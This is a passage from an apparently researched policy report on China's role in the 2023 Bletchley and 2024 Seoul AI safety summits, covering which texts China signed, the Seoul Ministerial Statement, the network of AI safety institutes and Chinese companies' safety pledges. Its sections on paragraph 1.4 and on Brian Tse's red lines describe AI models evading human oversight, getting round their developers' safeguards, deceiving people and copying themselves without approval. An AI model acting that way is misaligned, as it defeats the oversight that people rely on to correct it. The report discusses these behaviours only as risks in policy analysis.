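Other accounts of what the presidential office said are more ambiguous. An Associated Press story carried by Michigan Public, *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024), reports that China "doesn't plan to participate" in the virtual meeting, which could suggest that Beijing had a choice. A Korea Herald article carried by the Korean web portal Daum, *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable* (2024), cites an official as saying that China would be absent from the leaders' meeting but had accepted an invitation to the ministers' one. Neither contradicts The Korea Times, since a country without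 an invitation would not plan to attend. The UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes China but does not separate the two sessions, so it does not show which sessions China attended.

CSIS was right that the Seoul hosts invited China only to the ministers' session. It also said that the Seoul leaders' session "convened the same governments as the first summit". That is true if "the first summit" means the leaders' session at Bletchley, but not if it means the whole event, where 28 countries and the EU signed the declaration.

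It is less clear what happened at Bletchley. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that China was "not invited to more sensitive discussions" on the second day, and Reuters reported that the day's talks did not include Chinese representatives. But Wu Zhaohui did attend a meeting that day, as his ministry later announced. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that the ministry referred questions about his absence from public events to the British organisers and declined to say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal. A British spokesperson would not discuss individual countries' participation.

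So it is possible that Wu was in the room, saw the proposal and turned it down. Reuters reported speculation that China had not backed the agreement and that Britain wanted to present a united front. It also suggested that protocol might have kept Wu out of the photographs because he was junior to the other participants.

But Dowden had thought sessions for "like-minded countries working together" unsuitable for China, and Sunak presented the testing agreement in the same terms. The British Chair's Summary says that the parties agreed to the testing plan "in recognition of their existing close partnership". This suggests that the British planned the agreement for a group without China, and that they never asked China to join. That is still an inference, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for Seoul.

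Chinese state media did not necessarily treat the exclusion as a grievance. In *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration*, a report for China Daily's Hong Kong edition, Yang (2024) listed the parties to the Seoul Declaration and described the planned network without mentioning China's absence.

### Should China take part in joint testing?

Liz Truss doubted that Beijing would keep its word. This is a stronger objection to joint testing than to the Bletchley Declaration, because partners who exchange test results rely on each other to handle them properly. Reuters reported that some British lawmakers also questioned whether China, which the West regards as a technological rival and a military threat, belonged in meetings about sensitive technology.

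Evaluation material can itself be dangerous, because a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may contain questions and answers that a weapon-builder would want. In 2026 Canada's safety institute argued for maximum transparency about how evaluators work, except for data sets on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers and methods of getting round a model's safeguards. An institute that would keep these from the public also has reason to be careful about which governments see them.

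The argument for including China starts from how the Bletchley group divided responsibility for evaluating AI models. Each government was to ensure that models developed in its own country were evaluated, so no party was responsible for models developed in China, although each kept the right to protect its citizens from any model released on its territory. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post noted that China was second only to the United States in AI investment and development. It conceded that Truss might well be right about Chinese compliance but said Britain should still try to build consensus.

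Some American officials also saw common ground with China. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said in September 2024 that there were "certain risks that we are aligned in wanting to avoid", such as AI applied to nuclear weapons. She was discussing a meeting of a network that China did not belong to, according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*.

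*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the American policy institute IAPS, expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to admit the Chinese government. It suggested admitting particular Chinese scientists, university centres or technical organisations as associates or observers instead. This compromise could work for research on methods, but it would do much less for the exchange of confidential test results, because these participants cannot guarantee what their government would do with them.

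The case for keeping China out is strongest where governments share hazardous data or unpublished findings about a company's model. It is much weaker where they are agreeing on how to run a test, which has since been the focus of much of the institutes' joint work.

### The network of safety institutes

U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo announced the international AI safety network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) announced the network's first meeting, for 20 and 21 November in San Francisco. The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), and the early work covered AI-generated content, testing of general-purpose models and risk assessment for advanced systems.

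Kenya became a founding member without having joined either leaders' text, so China's absence from those texts did not in itself rule out Chinese membership. The membership list does not show whether Beijing ever wanted to join.

The network still exists but has changed its emphasis. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American centre that hosted the meeting remained involved, and NIST (2026) wrote that it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

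In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its advice on how to choose benchmarks, make evaluations comparable, get a model to show the most it can do, and keep proper logs. The members wrote it for third-party evaluators, but the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, expects governments and businesses outside it to need good measurement too (NAAIMES, 2026). This advice falls well short of the plan Sunak announced at Bletchley for governments to work together on testing models before release.

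The ten members are the same as in 2024, and China is not among them. Chinese authorities have started work on their own safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

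## The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, from which China was absent

China sent a delegation to the ministers' session of the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024 but did not join the 27 countries and the European Union that agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) that day. The leaders had adopted their own declaration without China the day before. In the statement, the ministers named specific ways in which frontier AI could pose "severe risks" and planned joint work on measuring them. Six months earlier, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm.

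### Who came and who signed

The best evidence that China attended comes from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate China's participation. Its *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists 19 governments, including China, among the main participants in the session. China is missing from its separate list of those that adopted the statement. Press reports from that day agree. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, wrote that China took part in the summit talks but did not sign, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreements.

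The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* contradicts this, reporting that Chinese representatives and companies "signed ministerial and business statements". This is almost certainly a mistake about the ministerial statement, because its opening sentence lists the ministers' countries and does not include China. The foundation may have confused the Chinese state with a Chinese company that made a pledge at the summit.

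No public account seems to name or quote the head of China's delegation. Two days before the session, The Korea Times reported that Beijing had "recently confirmed" that a "ranking official" would attend, but it did not name the official. After Bletchley, by contrast, China's science ministry announced that Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui had attended the second day's meeting, as The Japan Times (2023) reported.

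The statement begins "We, the Ministers of", but a country could sign it without sending a full minister. Japan signed, and its delegate, Nishida Shoji, was a parliamentary vice-minister.

A government did not need to attend the summit to be named in the statement. The UK government lists 20 governments as participants in the whole summit. The statement names all of them except China, and it also names eight countries that are not on the list.

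| Government | Named in the Bletchley Declaration | On the British list of participants in Seoul | Named in the Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil, Ireland | Yes | No | No |
| Mexico | No | No | Yes |
| New Zealand | Only from October 2024 | No | Yes |
| Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Netherlands, Nigeria | Yes | No | Yes |
| The other 19 signatories | Yes | Yes | Yes |

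The British list could be incomplete, but a Korean count supports it. The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* put the number of delegations at 21, including those of the EU and the United Nations. That leaves 19 governments, the same number as on the Japanese list. A programme published by the UK government mentions 30 countries, but as participants in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the Bletchley summit had launched, so the figure may refer to the report more than to the delegations in Seoul.

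Brazil, China and Ireland signed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul ministerial statement. Brazil and Ireland do not appear on the British list of participants in Seoul, and the EU, to which Ireland belongs, did sign. China is therefore the only Bletchley signatory known to have attended in Seoul without endorsing the statement.

New Zealand signed the Seoul statement five months before it joined the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists it as a confirmed attendee the day before Bletchley opened, but it was not among the declaration's original parties. Either it dropped out at the last moment or British officials were wrong to tell reporters that every nation present had signed.

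### The dangers the ministers named

Before the summit, a senior South Korean presidential official told reporters to expect "noticeable progress from the Bletchley Declaration" in defining AI's risks and deciding how to assess them. The Korea Times explained that the governments at Bletchley had not identified the risks in detail, because the discussions were at an early stage and countries saw the matter differently.

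In paragraph 1.3 of the Seoul statement, the ministers recognised that a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. At Bletchley the governments had mentioned only the broad field of "biotechnology". The Seoul wording concerns terrorists and other private groups, so no government had to discuss its own weapons programmes. The ministers also referred to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons and to Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors.

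Paragraph 1.4 is about control. The ministers recognised that severe risks could arise from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Capability here means what a model is able to do, and propensity means what it tends to do. They gave several examples:

- A model might get round the safeguards that its developers have built.
- It might manipulate or deceive people.
- It might engage in "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means copying itself and changing to suit new conditions, without explicit human approval.

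The Seoul wording is much more specific than the Bletchley clause on "unintended issues of control". A model that deceives its supervisors or copies itself without permission is acting against human intent in a way that makes it harder to correct. The ministers did not write that people might be unable to stop such a system, so their description falls just short of full loss of control.

Paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul statement also brought back an idea that was in the British draft of the Bletchley Declaration but not in the final text: that AI systems might themselves work to reduce human control. It is still not known who asked for that cut. If China did, paragraph 1.4 would have been a good reason for it not to join the Seoul statement.

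The word "catastrophic" does not appear in the Seoul statement, so China's missing signature cannot show that Beijing had changed its mind about that word.

### What the governments planned to do

The larger change from Bletchley was that ministers recognised, in paragraph 1.2, their own role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their jurisdictions. This part covers models that are "commercially or publicly available", so it excludes systems that a government builds purely for its own use.

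The ministers also recognised an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models developed in their countries that could pose severe risks. An external evaluation is a test by someone other than the developer. The words "increasing role" come from the Bletchley leaders' statement on testing, which the UK government published. In Seoul, the ministers extended a softer version of that statement's plan to a much larger group.

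The idea of risk thresholds was newer. A risk threshold is a level of capability or danger beyond which a model would pose severe risk unless its developer added safeguards. To use one, governments would have to:

1. choose a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon;
2. find a way to measure it;
3. decide what level would be severe without safeguards;
4. decide what should happen when a model reaches that level.

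The ministers dealt with the first three of these. They suggested criteria for judging a model, including its safeguards, its resistance to attack and the setting in which people use it, but did not agree on any number or test. They left out the fourth step, and no government committed to blocking a model that crossed a threshold.

According to the UK Government, participants at Bletchley discussed "gates" that a model would have to pass before release once it met certain capability thresholds, but the idea did not reach the declaration. Britain listed it among the "more ambitious policies" for later summits. The ministers in Seoul adopted the thresholds without requiring models to pass gates before release.

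Paragraph 1.5 is milder. It is mostly about dialogue with developers, whose particular responsibility for safety the governments had already affirmed at Bletchley.

In paragraph 1.6 the ministers planned to work through AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions" to "share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate", and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. An evaluation dataset is a collection of questions or tasks for testing a model. Sharing one is an operational commitment, unlike "cooperation", because an outsider can at least ask whether it happened. This passage also drew on a text that China had not joined, the statement of intent on safety science that leaders had adopted the day before.

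The ministers returned to thresholds near the end of the statement, in paragraph W3. They said they would work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France, less than nine months later.

The passages that correspond most closely in the two texts are these:

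| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, which China signed | Seoul Ministerial Statement, which China did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" |
| Weapons | Concern about "cybersecurity and biotechnology" | Help for non-state actors with "chemical or biological weapons" |
| Control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" |
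| Testing | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" | Governments have an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" |
| Levels of risk | "classifications and categorisations of risk", where appropriate | "thresholds at which the level of risk" would be severe |
| Shared work | An "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" | A plan to "share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate" |
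| Next step | "We look forward to meeting again in 2024" | Proposals "in advance of the AI Action Summit in France" |

The hosts described the result as firmer than it was. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The ministers had promised only to identify thresholds, and hoped to have proposals to consider. The safety paragraphs mostly use the verbs "recognize", "acknowledge" and "affirm", and come closest to a promise in the two passages that begin "we plan to".

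The Seoul statement also drops some wording from the Bletchley Declaration that had suited Beijing, including the references to "existing international fora" and "national circumstances". The ministers stressed "multilateral discussion" and noted their "different domestic capacities", but they aimed at "interoperability", or compatibility, between countries' work on AI safety. This made the statement less appealing than the Bletchley Declaration to a government that wanted the UN in charge and its own rules left alone.

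China also had less to dislike in the ministers' statement than in the leaders' text. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) commits the leaders to democratic values and to the G7's code of conduct, and the ministers mentioned neither. They kept references to human rights, which China had accepted at Bletchley, and added support for developing countries and for closing "AI and digital divides".

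### No explanation from Beijing, Seoul or London

No official explanation has come to light in Chinese, Korean or English.

The UK government came closest to addressing the absence of China's signature. In a note to editors under its press release, it said that China had taken part in person, with representatives from government, civil society, academia and companies. It added that China "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety" and that Britain looked forward to "continued engagement with China on this work". The note does not mention that China did not sign, but it directly follows a summary of the statement and a list of its signatories, so its writer presumably expected journalists to notice that China was missing.

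South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, and foreign minister, Cho Tae-yeol, both praised the outcome in closing remarks reported by The Asia Business Daily, which does not quote either of them on China. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, the president's office thought that continued contact could lead Chinese leaders to take part in later summits. This suggests that the South Koreans did not regard China's absence from the statement as a rupture, but as hosts they had every reason to sound positive.

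Chinese state media were no more informative. *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024), a China Daily report published the day after the session, listed the parties to the leaders' declaration and mentioned a Chinese company's safety pledge, but did not mention the ministers' statement or China's absence from it. China Daily might have been avoiding an awkward subject, but foreign newspapers also gave the leaders and the companies a good deal of space.

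Some outside analysts assumed that Beijing had made a choice. In *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024), the consultancy Trivium China joked that China had come to the party without intending to enjoy it. That may be right, but "holds back" doesn't explain why China was absent from the statement. That September, a foreign ministry spokesperson also gave no reason for China's decision not to back a text on military AI at another meeting in Seoul, according to Fox News.

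### Did China have the chance to sign?

Any explanation in which Beijing chose not to sign depends on the hosts having offered China the statement, which nobody has confirmed. The South Korean government said only that it had invited China to the session.

It would have been odd, though, for the hosts to withhold the text from a Chinese delegation that had come to Seoul to discuss it, when Britain was so keen to advertise China's involvement. They must have sent it to eight governments that do not seem to have been present, since they included those governments' names. Two of the eight, Mexico and New Zealand, were not original parties to the Bletchley Declaration. A distribution list for the draft, or a remark by a British or South Korean negotiator, would settle the question.

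### Slow clearance in Beijing

If China did receive the text, its officials may have run out of time to approve it. Several Chinese ministries share responsibility for AI, and a statement with plans for testing models and exchanging data would concern more of them than a general warning would. The Korea Times reported that Beijing had only "recently" confirmed its delegate, which is consistent with the government making decisions late.

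But at Bletchley too, Britain announced China's acceptance only six days before the summit opened, and China still signed on time. Delay also becomes a weaker explanation as time passes, because a government that only needed longer could have added its name later, as New Zealand did to the Bletchley Declaration. There is no sign that China has added its name to the Seoul statement. The case for delay would need evidence of when the hosts circulated the draft and whether Beijing asked for more time.

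### Relations with Washington and Seoul

Although their relations were poor, China and the United States held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, eight days before the ministers' session. Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry and Seth Center of the State Department co-chaired it. The newsletter Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese account, found "very limited consensus" and no agreement.

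That meeting could support either conclusion. It may have left Chinese officials reluctant to endorse another text that the United States favoured, or it may show that they were willing to discuss AI risk with Americans despite other tensions. Bletchley is better evidence, because China signed the declaration there two weeks after the United States had tightened its restrictions on chips. Bad relations alone did not keep China from endorsing the same text as the United States.

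There is also little to suggest that a quarrel with South Korea kept China from signing. South Korea had adopted a guest list that excluded China from the leaders' session, but China accepted the invitation to the ministers' session, and Premier Li Qiang went to Seoul four days later for a summit with the South Korean and Japanese leaders. To support this explanation, a document or an official would have to link the missing signature to a particular dispute.

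### The leaders' session of the day before

In Seoul the hosts reversed the order of the Bletchley sessions. The leaders met first, without China, and the next day the ministers wrote that they were "building upon" the priorities "discussed on day 1 of the AI Seoul Summit". If China had signed the ministers' statement, it would have endorsed the continuation of a meeting to which it had not been invited.

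This fits Beijing's known position, because China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposes "exclusive groups", and the ministers' plans for evaluations and data sharing came largely from texts that such a group had written. The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministers also discussed the network of safety institutes that President Yoon Suk Yeol had emphasised the previous day.

However, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were not in the leaders' group either, and they all signed. The exclusion may have bothered China more, since it sees itself as a leading AI power and would not want to follow an agenda set by the United States and its allies. This explanation is plausible, but the Chinese press reports on the summit contain no complaint from a Chinese official about the Seoul format that would support it.

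### The part given to safety institutes

The programme for the ministers' session called for participants to "present the work of national AI Safety Institutes". Nishida introduced Japan's, which had opened that February. China had no body of that name. The UK government counted Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore among the countries with an institute, and CSIS added that South Korea and Canada had announced theirs. CSIS described this as growth "among advanced democratic countries", and Beijing could easily have seen the institutes the same way.

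This explanation is weak because most of the signatories had no institute either. Those two counts include six of the 27 countries. For countries without an institute, the ministers also wrote "or other relevant institutions", which would have allowed China to put forward a university or a state laboratory.

The lack of an institute may still have mattered to China in a way it did not to Rwanda. A country with few developers could sign and wait to benefit from tests done elsewhere. China would have been joining a testing system in which its main rival already had an institute and a partnership with Britain, while China had neither. A Chinese request to change paragraph 1.6, or internal discussion of which body could represent the country, would be evidence for this.

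### The dangers and the commitments

China may have objected to the statement's substance, though probably not mainly to its description of the dangers. The Initiative had already called for cooperation against the misuse of AI by terrorists, and China's UN ambassador had spoken in 2023 of preventing "risks beyond human control".

In October 2024, five months after Seoul, China also welcomed discussion of AI at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty. In *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言* (2024), the Chinese delegation praised the organisation's efforts on AI governance and hoped that it would promote debate on AI and "chemical safety and security". The delegation used separate Chinese words for the two, *anquan* for safety and *anbao* for security, which avoids the usual ambiguity between them.

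This was still less than the ministers had written in Seoul. The delegation mentioned preventing misuse in general terms, without stating that a model might help someone make a chemical weapon, and spent much of its time on help for developing countries. China is also a full member of the OPCW, a treaty organisation, so its willingness to discuss the subject there does not show that it would accept the Seoul wording. Neither the OPCW statement nor the Initiative contains anything like paragraph 1.4 on deception and self-copying, and that passage may have gone too far for Beijing.

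The operational commitments are a more plausible explanation for China's absence. They are the biggest difference between what China signed and what it did not, and they would have affected China more than most of the countries that agreed to them. Chile, for example, could recognise a role in evaluating frontier models developed on its territory without expecting to have many to evaluate. China had some of the world's most active AI companies, so foreign governments could have cited the text when asking who had tested Chinese models and how. Agreed thresholds might later have given those governments grounds to call a Chinese model dangerous.

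However, the commitments were loose and carried no penalty. China could have signed, shared nothing and cited the words "as appropriate". The United States, Britain and France all had leading developers and signed, though as members of the leaders' group they had helped to shape the plans. The United Arab Emirates, which also signed, is a more useful comparison because it was outside that group and had its own developers, two of which (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute) attended the summit.

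The commitments therefore explain the missing signature better than the other reasons do, but this is an inference from the text and from what China stood to lose. No Chinese official has publicly objected to external evaluations, thresholds or data sharing in connection with Seoul. China's comments on the draft, if it sent any, would be the most direct evidence. Without them, the explanation would gain support if China repeatedly signed texts warning of extreme danger but avoided those asking governments to test, measure or share data.

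## Chinese companies and institutes that took part without a state signature

On 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers' session in Seoul, the Beijing company Zhipu AI joined 15 other developers in a pledge stricter than anything the ministers agreed to. The companies promised to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Over the next nine months, other Chinese companies, scientists and institutes accepted parts of the same agenda. None of them could sign for the Chinese state, but several had close ties to it, so their choices may show what the government was willing to tolerate.

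### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on the first day of the summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. Each signatory undertook to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release;
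2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it;
3. explain which safeguards would keep a model within those thresholds, such as changing its behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
4. set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all.

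The companies also promised that before the French summit they would publish safety frameworks explaining their approach. The ministers did not adopt anything like the fourth step when they met the next day.

Under the pledge, each company chooses its own thresholds and may keep details private if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. The pledge covers only models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a company with less advanced models could argue that the pledge doesn't apply to them.

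Under the text, companies should also define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and in line with international agreements that those governments have joined. Because Zhipu is a Chinese company, Beijing gained a possible say over its thresholds without having signed anything itself.

### The three Chinese signatories

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes it as a start-up with the third-largest share of China's market for business language models. The UK government highlighted Chinese participation in the summary at the top of its press release, which said that companies "including from China and the UAE" had agreed not to release models that were too risky.

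The creators of the commitments had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Singer argues that these companies did not necessarily lack interest, but he does not explain why they stayed out. They may have had too little time, or considered the offer and turned it down.

Two more start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list of signatories on 7 February, three days before the Paris summit opened, and MLex (2025) reported the same day that more Chinese companies had signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of China's best-known models, had not signed by June 2026.

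Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has not published the safety framework it promised. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, found no framework from the company in evidence up to 3 June 2026. An earlier edition, the institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), had listed one as published, but the company itself chose the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" in the 2026 survey.

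Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI controllable, but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and the solutions were still uncertain. The company also said it had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours.

Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, has been much bolder about extreme risk. He signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. No leader of the other eight companies in the index signed. Zhang's signature is only one person's, but it shows that endorsing a grave warning can be much easier than publishing the thresholds at which one's own company would stop.

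It is less certain whether MiniMax and 01.AI have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list from an American organisation that evaluates AI models, includes both among the signatories without one. Its contents suggest it dates from early 2025, and the 2026 index covers neither company, so they may have published one since.

Some organisations outside China have also lacked frameworks. The French company Mistral signed in May 2024 but had not published one by June 2026. Nvidia, Inflection AI and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute also had none, according to METR's older list.

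### The Chinese version of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a domestic pledge, the AI Safety Commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among them. The domestic pledge included large companies that had not joined the Seoul one.

The two pledges have much in common, and Singer found similar and sometimes identical language in them. The Chinese companies promised to form safety teams, test their models, be more open about them and do more research on frontier safety. The pledges differ mainly in how they treat thresholds.

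| Subject | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, for "severe and novel threats" | Safety and security testing, including red-teaming |
| Severe risk | Thresholds for "intolerable" risk | Processes for identifying and reducing risk, with less about thresholds |
| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights | More detailed provisions on data, software and hardware |
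| Open source | No specific provision | Appropriate safety measures for open-source projects |
| Follow-up | A public framework from each company | A request from the organisers for details of implementation |

Singer suggests that China avoided red lines, or fixed limits on what a model may do, because it wanted AI to boost the economy. After the government's crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, it was also trying to show that it would not overregulate the industry. His explanation is plausible, but he cites no official who gave it.

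The state had much closer ties to this pledge than to the one in Seoul. The AI Industry Alliance, which is guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, launched the pledge. According to Concordia AI, the alliance works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), one of the ministry's think tanks. CAICT asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and the data sets they used for testing. It mentioned the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged the companies to share their own methods for evaluating risk.

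Singer notes that recommendations the alliance's working groups made in 2019 and 2020 became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He also thought that the domestic pledge might prepare more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul one. That has mostly not happened. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul pledge six weeks later, but the domestic pledge seems to have served the larger companies as a substitute.

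On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and other institutions released an expanded version. It added provisions on international cooperation and on preventing frontier AI risks, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025), a report for the Chinese technology site IT Home. Even so, the Future of Life Institute, in comparing how companies should reduce risk, quotes the Chinese text as calling for clear "processes and measures", while the Seoul text includes a promise not to release a model at all.

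### Brian Tse in the ministers' session

Brian Tse, a Chinese speaker at the ministers' meeting in Seoul, called for firm limits. He is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation whose survey of Chinese safety research had featured in the British debate before Bletchley. Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited to the Seoul summit. Tse introduced himself to the ministers as the head of a social enterprise and did not speak for the Chinese delegation.

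He asked governments to agree on red lines, meaning risks that the international community would not tolerate. He suggested starting with the concerns in the Bletchley Declaration and five red lines that Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had agreed on at a meeting in Beijing. These include an AI system's potential to deceive people and to copy itself autonomously. The ministers named both dangers in their statement that day.

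Tse also wanted an international testing network that would cover every major centre of frontier AI development. He told the ministers that China already had a government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories testing models for cybersecurity and other risks. China could have put these bodies forward for the ministers' joint work on testing.

Tse's third request went beyond the ministers' plans. He proposed that crossing a threshold should trigger an agreed response, which might include compulsory safety research and human oversight until developers had proved the system safe. At least one participant from China therefore supported red lines, but it is unclear from his remarks what the official delegation thought of them.

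### The scientific report

Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, which Britain launched at Bletchley to review research on general-purpose AI. Governments nominated the members of its expert advisory panel, and other researchers wrote the text. The report is not a declaration, and a government does not endorse its findings by nominating an expert.

| Edition | Date | Chinese participation or content |
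|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group |
| First full report | January 2025 | Zeng Yi sat on the expert advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser and Ng was on the writing team |
| Second full report | February 2026 | The writers discussed China's safety framework and the domestic pledge of the 17 companies |

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a Carnegie study (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), counts three leading Chinese scientists among those who helped to oversee the first full edition, but names only Zeng and Zhang. Zeng's seat on the panel is the closest link to the Chinese state because governments chose the panel's members. Zhang, who co-convened the 2023 Ditchley Park meeting, and Ng had no comparable official role.

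Singer and Munga (2026) introduced the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second full edition, on 3 February 2026 as the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. According to China Daily, the report, which began at a British summit, highlighted version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework for its guidance on classifying risks and responding to them.

Chinese participation in the report shows that Beijing was comfortable with its scientists helping to assess extreme risks under a foreign chair, which is evidence that it does not object to the subject itself. But the report does not commit any government to test models or share data, so participation cannot show how Beijing felt about those parts of the Seoul statement.

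### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the Paris summit. It describes itself as China's counterpart to safety institutes in other countries.

In June 2024, Chinese speakers at a conference in Beijing responded warmly to the suggestion of a national safety institute. In July the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI *anquan*. It did not specify which risks it meant, but some people took the goal as a sign that an institute might follow. Singer and colleagues report that several groups then competed to become the national institute, setting up bodies in Beijing and Shanghai and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

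The institutions formed a coalition so that none of them had to lose. Its eight founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-backed laboratories and two think tanks with government ties, including CAICT. Tsinghua is the centre of the group and provides its address and telephone number. Andrew Yao, who before Bletchley had joined Western scientists in calling for tighter regulation, gave the keynote speech at the launch.

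The extent of CnAISDA's official backing is less clear. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, wrote that it was "established with government support". Concordia AI noted in its newsletter on early 2025 that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed CnAISDA, although Chinese state media had covered it extensively. Singer and colleagues found the claim of support credible but could not identify the responsible department. They thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

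A meeting in July 2025 lends some support to that guess. CnAISDA hosted a plenary session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and 汪 reports that the director of a centre under the commission and the city's executive vice-mayor spoke there. Their appearances show that officials were willing to take part in the association's events, but don't prove that the commission oversees it.

So far CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in discussions abroad and to advise the government at home. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it tested models itself or had its own staff or budget. Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff and about £50 million a year. Several of CnAISDA's members test models, including the organisations that Tse described in Seoul. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), Elmgren and colleagues still saw obstacles to turning its ambitions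 into influence.

The association's launch document contains some of the strongest language on catastrophic risk from any Chinese institution with ties to the state. Its English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Bletchley Declaration did not use the word "existential". The document also proposes scientific agreement on red lines and ways to stop dangerous models from spreading.

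The Chinese version keeps the words for "catastrophic" and "existential" but calls only for early warning about such systems, without mentioning thresholds. The demand for a measurable level of danger is therefore clearer in the English text. The Chinese version also keeps the passage on red lines, so this is not a systematic softening. Perhaps the translator added "thresholds" because foreign readers knew the term.

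### Did Beijing tacitly consent?

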